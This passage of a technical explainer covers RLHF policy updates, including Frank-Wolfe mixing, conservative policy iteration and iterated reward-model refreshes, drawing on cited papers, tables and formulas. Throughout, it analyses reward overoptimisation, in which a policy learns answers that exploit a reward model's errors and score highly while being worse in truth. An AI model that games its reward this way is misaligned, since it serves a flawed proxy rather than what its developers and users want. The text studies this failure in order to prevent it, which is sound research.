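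Other algorithms keep the changing reward but don't search for the best policy in every round. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy and colleagues describe training as a game between one player who sets the reward and another who chooses the policy. Frank-Wolfe is the version in which the reward is the slope at the average of all past policies and the second player always finds the best response. Replacing the best response with a single reinforcement learning update per round reduces the number of samples their theorems require from about 1/ε³ to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall. Neither figure includes estimating the occupancy measure, so the reduction may be smaller in practice.

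Lin and colleagues also use gradual updates. In each round, their algorithm takes a natural policy gradient step, which is closer to TRPO than to Frank-Wolfe. The algorithm returns a mixture that picks one of the policies from training at random. When each round uses only new samples, the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the shortfall ε takes 16 times as many samples. Reusing old samples lowers this to 1/ε², apart from an error that depends on which policies the model can represent.

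### Conservative policy iteration

A similar update works for ordinary rewards. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to prevent a common failure of approximate methods, in which switching to a policy that looks better makes performance worse. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, estimates the advantage of each action under the current policy π. It then finds a policy π′ that chooses actions with high advantages, and updates every state's action probabilities to

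(1 − α)π(a | s) + απ′(a | s).

As in the door-and-coin task, expected reward is curved in the action probabilities, so the size of the share still matters. Let A be the average advantage of π′ over the states that π visits. Kakade and Langford prove that the gain is at least

(α / (1 − γ)) × (A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))),

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest average advantage of π′ in any state, ignoring its sign. The penalty is proportional to α² for small shares, so a small enough share helps whenever A is positive.

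If value is normalised to lie between 0 and the maximum reward R, a share of (1 − γ)A / (4R) guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R). With γ = 0.99, A = 0.1 and R = 1, the share is only 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. The algorithm stops when it cannot find a policy with a large enough advantage. *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (2022) measures progress by the equivalent of the Frank-Wolfe gap, the largest gain in value predicted from the current slope.

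A zero gap no longer proves that the policy is optimal, because expected reward isn't concave in the action probabilities. A policy that never opens the door and never picks up the coin has a gap of zero. Opening the door earns nothing if the agent then ignores the coin, and the agent never reaches the coin, so it can't learn that picking it up is worthwhile. Kakade and Langford therefore start some episodes in states that the policy would rarely reach. If some start with the door already open, the agent can learn the advantage of picking up the coin.

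Storage is another difficulty, because conservative policy iteration produces a mixture of all the policies found so far, as *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) points out. Schulman and colleagues noted in their TRPO paper that mixtures are rarely used in practice, and they replaced α with a measure of distance between any two policies.

Choosing between the old and new policies at each step also affects long answers much more than choosing once per answer. If a language model draws each token from the new policy with probability 0.1%, 63% of 1,000-token answers will include at least one token from that policy. If it instead chooses a policy once per answer with the same probability, 0.1% of answers will come from the new policy.

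### Why a small share doesn't correct a wrong reward

None of the experiments above uses a language model or a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the case for using Frank-Wolfe updates in RLHF rests on theory. That theory also gives reasons for caution.

With a curved goal, a small enough share always helps if the gap is positive. No such guarantee holds for a flawed reward model. If the true objective is an average over answers, replacing a share α of the old policy with a candidate policy changes the true objective by

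α × (candidate's true reward − old policy's true reward).

If the candidate is worse than the old policy, mixing in any positive share of it does harm, though a smaller share does less harm in one update.

The candidate policy may well be worse, because the search covers answers the reward model has no data on. In the earlier example of rare exploits, one answer in 1,000 had a true reward of −2 but a very high score. Nearly all the highest-scoring answers are exploits, so a Frank-Wolfe search would find a policy that produces them. Mixing in 5% of that policy would lower the true reward by 0.1. By contrast, the best policy within a KL limit of 0.66 nats raised the true reward by 0.85, because it still mostly gave ordinary answers that the reward model scored correctly.

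Kakade and Langford's condition for their search allows the advantage estimates to be poor in a few states, because it averages the error over the states the policy visits. Within each state, however, it uses the largest error for any action. To meet this condition for a chatbot that gives one-shot answers, the reward model would have to be accurate for every possible answer to a typical prompt, including those that no annotator has seen.

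The limit that mixing places on movement also does little to protect a reward model. The total variation between the old and new policies is at most α, but KL and chi-squared have no such limit. The next table shows what happens when the reward model wrongly scores one answer above all the others, which it scores equally. The last column is for the best policy within a KL limit of 0.01 nats.

| Old probability | After mixing in 5% | KL of the mixture (nats) | Chi-squared of the mixture | After a step of 0.01 nats |
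|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 14.5% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.15 | 2.5 | 0.8% |
| 1 in a million | 5.0% | 0.49 | 2,500 | 0.16% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.0% | 0.84 | 2.5 million | 0.08% |

The two methods have the same effect on a common answer. But mixing gives an answer whose old probability was one in a million about 30 times as much probability as the KL-limited step does. The KL-limited step therefore moves the policy less where comparisons are scarce.

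Mixing protects the old policy's answers, since no answer loses more than a share α of its probability. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, one update with α = 0.05 can therefore lower the average true reward by at most 0.05. But this limit applies only to a single update. After 14 updates at 5%, less than half of the policy would come from the original, and after 45, less than a tenth would.

With a fixed reward model and one-shot answers, there is also no reason within the algorithm to keep α small. The estimated goal is linear, so its curvature is zero and the estimated gain is highest at α = 1. If developers impose a smaller α, every update finds the same candidate, and the policy moves in a straight line towards it.

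That line can miss better policies. In the earlier example where the proxy swapped the top two of three answers, steepest ascent passed through a policy with a true reward of 0.89 before the true reward fell to 0.80. Frank-Wolfe updates would move directly towards answer 1, so the true reward would rise steadily from 0.60 to 0.80.

Developers could make the method safer by starting training from the policy that supplied the comparisons and considering only candidates within a fixed KL or chi-squared limit of it. Both measures are convex, so any mixture of policies within the limit is also within it. The trained policy therefore stays within the limit however many updates it receives, which is an advantage over trust regions that move with the policy.

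With a fixed reward model, the updates would eventually reach the same policy as a single optimisation within the limit, so mixing would add nothing. Mixing would help if the goal also included variety, because the reward for variety would change after each update. The limit on the search would then guard against errors in the reward model, and the share α would control the error from the goal's curvature.

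## When should the reward model be refreshed, and what does a refresh fix?

Trust regions, KL penalties and Frank-Wolfe updates limit how far the policy moves but leave the reward model unchanged. A refresh updates the reward model. Researchers call the repeated process iterated RLHF, and each round has four steps.

1. Sample pairs of answers from the current policy.
2. Ask raters which answer in each pair is better.
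3. Retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
4. Optimise the policy against the new reward model, then start again.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formalises the difference from ordinary RLHF. In round t of the loop, the answers come from a policy π_t optimised against the previous reward model, so each reward model influences the data used to train the next.

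That influence is useful because optimisation makes a reward model's mistakes easier to find. In the earlier example of rare exploits, one in 1,000 of the original policy's answers was an exploit, so only about 2 in 1,000 random pairs would contain one exploit and one ordinary answer. Once the policy has moved 0.66 nats, 5% of its answers are exploits, and about 95 in 1,000 pairs are mixed in this way. The true reward is still rising at that distance, so a refresh could correct the error before it did net harm. At 2.51 nats, about 410 in 1,000 pairs are mixed, but the true gain has already fallen from its peak of 0.87 to 0.50.

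Anthropic was an early user of the loop. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating the reward model and the policy roughly once a week with new human comparisons. Anthropic's reward models had been poorly calibrated for high-scoring answers, which were scarce in the original data.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

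*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how the loop affects overoptimisation. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion replaced human raters. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared the current policy's answers to 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, and the researchers then trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They set β to only 0.0001, so the policies could move hundreds of nats.

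In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergences, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained in the fourth round with every version of the method.

The versions differed partly in how they used old comparisons. Pooling the comparisons from every round gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest 1,000, or a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, worked less well. But pooling also gives the reward model more data (4,000 comparisons by the fourth round), which Gao and colleagues had already found reduces overoptimisation. The version with only the latest comparisons is therefore a better test of whether recent answers matter,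 because it trained each reward model on the same number of comparisons as in the first round. It still avoided the first round's collapse.

Pooling the data makes each round of reward-model training longer, so Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models themselves. They averaged the models' scores, averaged their weights, or took the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or weights worked about as well as using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging scores or taking the lowest came close to the performance of pooling by the fourth round.

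The experiment also gives direct evidence that a reward model is most accurate near its training data. The researchers standardised the proxy and gold scores and compared their distributions on 2,000 new instructions. In each round, the two distributions became more alike until the policy's answers resembled those in the reward model's training data, then diverged as the policy moved away from that data. They diverged fastest in the first round.

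### Why the policy may need a restart

After retraining the reward model, developers can continue training the latest policy or start again from the supervised model. Restarting discards the policy's progress, but Wolf and colleagues found that it was the most robust choice.

When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round. Its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round, although the reward model had new comparisons each time. Policies that restarted from the supervised model improved in every round, using the same method of sampling old comparisons. As a compromise, averaging the latest policy's weights with those of its own starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

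Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety during the longer training. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of good answers that the policy already produces, so a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time has little to learn from, even if its rewards are correct. Its answers also make poor training data, because comparing two nearly identical answers reveals little about what people want.

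A refresh corrects the rewards for later training but does not undo what the policy learned from earlier rewards. Developers who want to keep the policy's progress need to refresh the reward model before the policy's outputs lose much of their variety. Restarting from the supervised model is safer when the reward model may already have made the policy worse, because the supervised model still has its original variety and the pooled comparisons include raters' judgments of the failures.

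These experiments used small models, a noiseless rater and an unusually weak KL penalty. A stronger penalty would keep each policy closer to its starting point and might make recovery easier.

### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues, in their paper on off-policy corrected reward modelling, refit the reward model to the original comparisons with different weights. If π₁ is the supervised model and π is the current policy, a comparison between answers y and y′ receives the weight

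w = [π(y | x) π(y′ | x)] / [π₁(y | x) π₁(y′ | x)].

With enough data, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh comparisons from the current policy. Reweighting worked very well in the earlier two-dimensional task.

For larger moves, however, a few comparisons receive almost all the weight. By a standard estimate, the n weighted comparisons are as informative as n/(1 + χ²)² equally weighted ones, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the policies, assumed to be the same for every prompt. The factor is squared because each comparison involves two answers. The next table applies this estimate to the roughly 278,000 comparisons in the language-model experiments, using best-of-n policies as examples.

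| Current policy | KL from the supervised model (nats) | Equivalent number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.4 | 10,000 |
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 110 |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.9 | 1 |

Policies in the experiments moved tens of nats, so the exact weights would have been useless. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened them by capping each weight at 10 and then raising it to the power 0.001.

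In their main experiments, training had up to three stages. After each stage, they retrained the reward model with the new weights and made the current policy the reference for the KL penalty. They also reset the optimiser and the value function, which PPO uses to estimate advantages. They used a gold reward model to compare the final answers with reference answers.

| Model and task | One stage of ordinary training | Three stages with reweighting |
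|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the others is a single run. The gain for Pythia 2.8B probably overstates the benefit, because the same team later reached 68.5% with a fixed reference and a tuned β in its work on reference resets. Three stages also beat ordinary PPO, by 70.4% to 57.0%, when GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the labels and judged the results.

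### What the weights contributed

An ablation on Pythia 1B separated the changes, with one run of each version.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Resetting only the optimiser and value function | 60.0% |
| Changing only the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing only the reference produced 7.9 of the 9.0 points that the two-stage method gained. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs, since the standard deviation across the three runs in the main experiment was 2.7 points for PPO and 2.9 for the two-stage method.

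The flattened weights make it even less likely that reweighting caused the improvement. A pair of answers that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the current policy still has a weight of 0.905, and one that has become e⁵⁰ times more likely has a weight of 1.002. The new reward model is therefore trained on almost the same loss as the old one. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the exponent roughly corresponds to averaging the log-ratio over the tokens, but averaging over their 106-token answers would require an exponent of about 0.009.

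Stronger weighting made no consistent difference. Two-stage win rates were 74.3% with an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% with 0.003, 74.3% with 0.01 and 72.2% with 0.03. All four beat PPO's 64.4% in the same comparison, but every two-stage version also changed the KL reference.

Retraining may still have helped for another reason. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can make different mistakes, so replacing one with the other may stop the policy from exploiting the first one's mistakes. A run that retrained the reward model with equal weights would test this, but Ackermann and colleagues did not report one. Their results support training in stages with a moving reference, but do not show whether importance weights help a language model's reward model.

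### Refreshing with labels from the models themselves

Two other methods avoid human labels by treating the models' own outputs as evidence of which answer is better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which updates a small part of the reward model at every training step. R2M uses both the text of an answer and the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors the policy computes while processing that text. For each prompt, it pairs the answers with the highest and lowest current scores, labels the higher-scoring one as better, and trains on the pair. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores, which tend to shrink as the policy's answers become more alike.

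The RLOO algorithm compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. When combined with RLOO, R2M raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. On Reddit summaries, it raised a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%.

Retraining on such labels without the hidden states was less reliable: it raised the AlpacaEval figure to 31.0% but lowered the summarisation figure to 66.9%. Replacing the hidden states in R2M with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval figure to 25.4%. The hidden states therefore seem to add useful information about quality.

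R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. But those comparisons came from a fixed dataset, so they don't show whether the reward model became more accurate on the current policy's answers. If an answer that exploits the reward model scores highest in its group, R2M labels it as the best, and training on that pair raises its score further. Other pairs or changes in the hidden states might correct the mistake.

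In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) improve a policy against the current reward model, then refresh the reward model using pairs of answers from the old and new policies, with the new policy's answer labelled as better. They mix these pairs with earlier comparisons scored by the original reward model. Without the old-new pairs, the final policy's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 6.3 points lower.

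An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model started with a length-adjusted win rate of 23.1% on AlpacaEval 2. Two policy updates with a reward-model update between them raised it to 54.1%. Three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model reached only 47.2%, despite using more prompts for policy training. The updated reward models also helped Mistral 7B, even though their training pairs came from the Llama policy. Mistral's win rate was 46.8% with the latest reward model and 42.0% with the original.

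Labelling the newer answer as better is reasonable while the true objective is rising, but wrong on average once it has peaked. In the example of rare exploits, a policy at 2.51 nats has a much higher proxy reward than one at 0.66 nats, but a lower true reward. A reward model trained to prefer the later policy's answers would give exploits even higher scores.

As safeguards, Shi and colleagues select the policy checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy and discard pairs in which the new answer scores much worse than the old one. Both checks use the existing reward model's scores, so they can't detect errors that this model makes confidently. The researchers warn that unlimited iterations may lead to overoptimisation.

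Both methods worked well over short runs, but neither guarantees a correction when the reward model is confidently wrong. An occasional batch of independent human labels would provide a check on such errors and cost less than labelling every round.

### How retraining can reinforce an error

Retraining the reward model on new labels does not always correct the policy, even when the labels are accurate. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study loops in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. They call this alignment collapse.

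The earlier example about detail shows how this happens. The true reward is again 4x − x², where x is the amount of detail, and the reward model can represent only straight lines. In each round, raters compare the current policy's answers with those of a fixed reference policy, which contain no detail and have a true reward of zero. To match the raters' judgements, the reward model's line must rise by 4x − x² between 0 and x, so its slope is 4 − x, whereas the true slope at x is 4 − 2x.

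| Detail x | True reward | Slope of the retrained reward model | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The best answer has x = 2, but the reward model's slope there is still 2, so the policy keeps adding detail. Without a KL penalty, it stops only at x = 4, where its answers are no better than the reference answers. This happens even if developers retrain the reward model after every small step and the raters make no mistakes. The reward model correctly predicts the difference between the current and reference answers but mispredicts the effect of adding more detail.

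The two slopes differ by −x, which is the effect of retraining. Adding one unit of detail lowers the slope of the next reward model by 1, which lowers the score of an answer with detail x by x points. An ordinary policy gradient omits this effect because it treats the reward model as fixed.

For the general case, let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. Let J be the expected reward minus the KL penalty, and L the reward model's training loss. If φ\* minimises L for the current policy's answers, the full gradient is

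dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ\*/dθ), where dφ\*/dθ = −H⁻¹ ∂²L/∂φ∂θ.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to φ. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. Gauthier and colleagues call the second term the parameter-steering gradient, because it measures how the policy's answers change the next reward model. In the example, ∂J/∂φ is x and dφ\*/dθ is −1, so the missing term is −x.

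The example also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to have raters compare pairs of the current policy's own answers that differ slightly in their amount of detail. The retrained line would then have a slope of 4 − 2x, parallel to the tangent, and the policy would stop at x = 2. A refresh restores the local approximation only if the new comparisons measure the effect of small changes to the policy. That requires some variety in the current answers, which is another reason to refresh before the policy loses it.

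### When collapse occurs, and a proposed remedy

Gauthier and colleagues tested ordinary iterated training on an artificial task with ten-dimensional actions and a single best point. When the reward model had two layers of 32 units and was trained on only the 50 most recent samples, the policy first improved and then drifted away from the best point. Widening the layers to 256 units largely prevented this drift. Keeping the 500 most recent samples did not reliably help, but keeping every sample allowed the policy to approach the best point. Wolf and colleagues found a similar benefit from keeping old data when they pooled comparisons.

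Their own remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the missing term to the reward. Calculating the term exactly is impractical for a large model because it requires the inverse of H. A cheaper version for directly scored answers adds

−γ (r − U) ‖∇r‖²,

where r is the reward model's score, U is the true reward, ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters, and γ sets the strength. This lowers the reward of overrated answers and raises that of underrated ones. The adjustment is largest for answers whose scores would change most with retraining. On the artificial task, it brought the policy to the best point.

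U is unknown in practice, so another version of the method estimates the error from the last update to the reward model. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the reward model probably overrated it, so the method lowers the reward further. In the language-model experiment, this estimate had the same sign as the true error for about 93% of the candidate answers.

That experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers, and the algorithm selected one to fine-tune the policy and update the reward model. A frozen Llama model supplied the preferences. Another language model judged the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions.

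| Comparison with ordinary iterated training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction based on the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from reward-model updates | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The 63.2% is not a fair measure of the benefit of foresight, because that version used the simulated rater's preferences to choose among all eight answers, while ordinary training used them only to update the reward model. The 54.6% is more relevant to practice. It is statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.03). But it comes from a single training run of each method, and nearly half the comparisons were ties.

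The judge compared the trained policies only with one another, so these results also don't show that ordinary training had caused a collapse. Only the reward model's final layer was trainable, which should make collapse more likely. Using a larger reward model and keeping old comparisons are better-supported precautions than the new correction, for developers who can do both.

### How often to refresh

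Refreshing the reward model more often reduces how far the policy moves against each version. But if the total number of labels is fixed, each refresh adds fewer new labels.

Suppose the error from distance is proportional to the square of each step's length, as it is for a tangent, and would be 0.5 if the policy covered the whole distance with one reward model. Suppose also that the error from limited labels would be 0.05 with one reward model, and that for each step it is proportional to the step's length and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels used. The next table shows the total error if developers divide the distance and the labels equally between steps, in the worst case, where all the errors have the same sign.

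| Reward models trained | Total error, new labels only | Total error, pooled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

If each reward model uses only its own labels, the best number of reward models is seven. This number grows with the cube root of the total number of labels, so eight times as many labels would justify twice as many reward models. If each reward model also uses all the earlier labels, the error from limited labels never exceeds 0.10, however many refreshes are made. The total error is then lowest with about 200 reward models, but it hardly changes beyond 100. This assumes that old comparisons remain as informative as new ones, which is too optimistic for a policy that has moved far. Both results also assume that a reward model's error shrinks with the square of the step, which need not be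 true of a flawed reward model.

Every refresh has other drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. On Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues needed 52 minutes to compute new weights and retrain the reward model, compared with 169 minutes of PPO per stage. Three stages took 19% longer than ordinary training. In their experiments, stages of 100,000 samples gave better results than shorter stages with more frequent retraining. They suggest that PPO's value function, which they reset at each stage, did not have time to become accurate again in the shorter stages. Frequent refreshes are therefore more practical when developers can update the existing networks instead of restarting them.

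*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compares three training schedules for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Offline training collects all the labels on responses from the initial policy and fits one reward model. Periodic training restarts the policy and reward model from their initial versions and refits them after every 25,600 labels, or about eight times for 200,000 labels. Online training makes a small update to both after every 64 labels, or about 3,100 updates in total.

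The paper's best online method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. The schedule accounts for only part of this tenfold saving, because the method also uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers raters compare. The researchers project a thousandfold saving at 1 million labels, but this is an extrapolation.

Frequent updates alone did not make training stable. Earlier online algorithms improved for a time and then deteriorated sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every answer, without lowering the learning rate.

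In the experiment that updated the reward model after every 64 labels, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the raters, so new labels arrived immediately. With human raters, updating that often could leave the training hardware idle while people read the answers. Developers can reduce the waiting by collecting larger batches, as Anthropic did with its weekly updates, but then the policy has to change more slowly between refreshes or be optimised further against an outdated reward model.

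## Is distance from the old policy the right thing to limit?

Raising the probability of an answer from 1% to 50% moves a policy to a KL divergence of 1.6 nats from the old one, whether the answer is excellent or useless. KL divergence therefore doesn't measure whether a policy is improving or getting worse.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study of training with unreliable automatic checkers, analyses a KL penalty on the split between good and bad answers. The penalty pulls the log-odds of a bad answer back towards their starting value, at a speed proportional to how far they have moved. If the policy starts wrong half the time, the pull is equally strong whether training has cut its errors to 5% or raised them to 95%. Whether the true objective improves depends more on the kind of mistakes the reward model makes.

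### Harmless, helpful and harmful errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors by their effect on policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest case, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Training changes the logit of answer y at the rate

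π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where r(y) is the answer's score and V is the policy's current average score. An answer's logit therefore rises fastest if the policy already gives that answer often and the score is well above average.

If an answer's score is wrong but below the average, the error usually does no harm, because training makes the answer rarer whatever its exact score. The average rises during training, so the answer's score stays below it. The error does harm if the answer is actually the best one available.

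Errors about answers that the policy almost never gives also have little effect, since π(y) is tiny. However, Shang and colleagues prove this only for a limited training time T, and the probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as T grows. A rare exploit can therefore be harmless early in training and still dominate later, which is consistent with the earlier example in which exploits that made up one answer in 1,000 ruined a policy. Suppose the reward model is wrong by up to 2 points about some answers, and the policy must stay within a total variation distance of 0.01 from one trained on the true reward. With features of length 1, their bound requires the initial total probability of those answers to be below one in 2.2 million for T = 1, and below one in 49 billion for T = 2.

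Some reward model errors help the policy learn. Suppose a prompt has an excellent answer with a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer with a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and many bad answers with rewards of −1 that share the remaining 79%. The average reward is −0.62. The excellent answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.28, more than 17 times as fast. The excellent answer therefore loses probability at first. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and learning almost stops. If the reward model had wrongly given the mediocre answer −1, the excellent answer would have gained probability from the start.

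Shang and colleagues simulated training with these three reward levels and found that the policy stalled for longer when the best answer started out rarer. They also proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long, but their proof guarantees only that the ratio between the two training times grows about threefold when the best answer is made a million times rarer.

A reward error can also do harm by stalling the policy, without leading to overoptimisation. If the reward model rates a bad answer as mediocre, and the policy produces that answer more often than the best one, the policy can stall on it even though the best answer still scores highest. This differs from the more familiar problem, in which a bad answer scores higher than the best one.

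The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple linear policy. The theorem about stalling also assumes that learning one answer has no direct effect on the logits of the others. If the best and mediocre answers have similar features, learning the mediocre one need not hinder learning the best one. If their features are opposed, the policy may never reach the best answer.

### Testing the classification on language models

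Researchers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the highest score. Shang and colleagues changed this measure to ignore a wrong ranking if the rejected answers score below the policy's average. They then trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models, using another reward model as a substitute for the true objective.

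The new measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would improve a policy most. But its rank correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so ignoring these errors explains little of why some reward models work better than others. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help.

Shang and colleagues tested stalling more directly by giving a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model prompts with two extra requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave partial credit, with half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave one point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. There were exceptions,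 including unequal pairs that the model learned quickly with partial credit but failed to learn without it. An all-or-nothing reward also gives no guidance until the model happens to meet both requirements.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Training can stall even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. If all the answers that a policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, then r(y) − V is close to zero for each of them and the policy hardly changes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the spread of these scores the reward variance. They prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the true one, is at least proportional to

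(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

Ranking accuracy does not measure variance. A reward model could score a policy's three usual answers at 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, in the right order, and provide almost no training signal. Conversely, a reward model that gives one good answer a high score can raise the true reward quickly even if it ranks almost all the other answers wrongly. Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, uses only the ranking, so a reward model that ranks perfectly is always optimal for it.

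To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against several rewards, after putting them on the same scale. Five were reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. Another kept the true reward's ranking but compressed the differences between scores. The table shows three of the five reward models, the compressed reward and the true reward.

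| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

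After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. The negative correlation does not show that accuracy is harmful, since there were only a few rewards and one was designed to be accurate but slow. In a separate test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies.

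Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. The variance of the reward model's scores mainly affects how quickly the policy gets there. A small KL divergence may therefore mean only that the reward model gives the policy's answers similar scores, not that training is safe.

### Steering towards flat regions

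If accuracy matters more than distance, training could aim for regions where the reward model is likely to be accurate, however far they are from the old policy. Ackermann and colleagues propose doing this with gradient regularization in their work on reference resets. The method subtracts a penalty from the expected reward. This penalty is proportional to the squared length of the expected reward's gradient.

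1. Penalising large gradients leads training to flat optima, where small changes to the network's parameters barely affect the proxy reward.
2. At a flat optimum, the policy rarely produces two similar answers with very different scores.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, any such pair reveals an error in the reward model, so a policy that rarely produces such pairs avoids errors of this type.

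The last step comes with a formula. Suppose the true rewards of similar answers differ by at most 0.1, but 10% of random pairs from the policy consist of similar answers whose scores differ by more than 2. The reward model's comparison loss on the policy's answers is then higher than the true reward's by at least

2 × (σ(2) − σ(0.1))² × 0.1 = 0.025.

The exact gradient of the penalty requires second derivatives, so the algorithm estimates it from two ordinary gradients. It calculates the gradient g at the current parameters φ, makes a small trial step to φ + εg, and calculates the gradient g′ there. The update is

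φ ← φ + η [g − (γ/2)(g′ − g)/ε],

where η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of the penalty. For example, take a slope of 2, with γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. If the slope at the trial point is 2.4, the term in brackets falls from 2 to 1. If it is 1.6, as on the curve 4x − x² at x = 1, the term rises to 3. The update slows down where the reward is getting steeper and speeds up where it is levelling off.

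Both gradients use the same sampled answers. In one experiment, sampling took 7.4 seconds per step, and computing the second gradient lengthened the policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, so the method added about 1% to the total time.

Ackermann and colleagues compared the method with a KL penalty on AlpacaFarm's instructions and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They report the win rate against reference answers for AlpacaFarm and the percentage of test problems solved for GSM8K.

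| Task and source of reward | Qwen 2.5 model size | Neither | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
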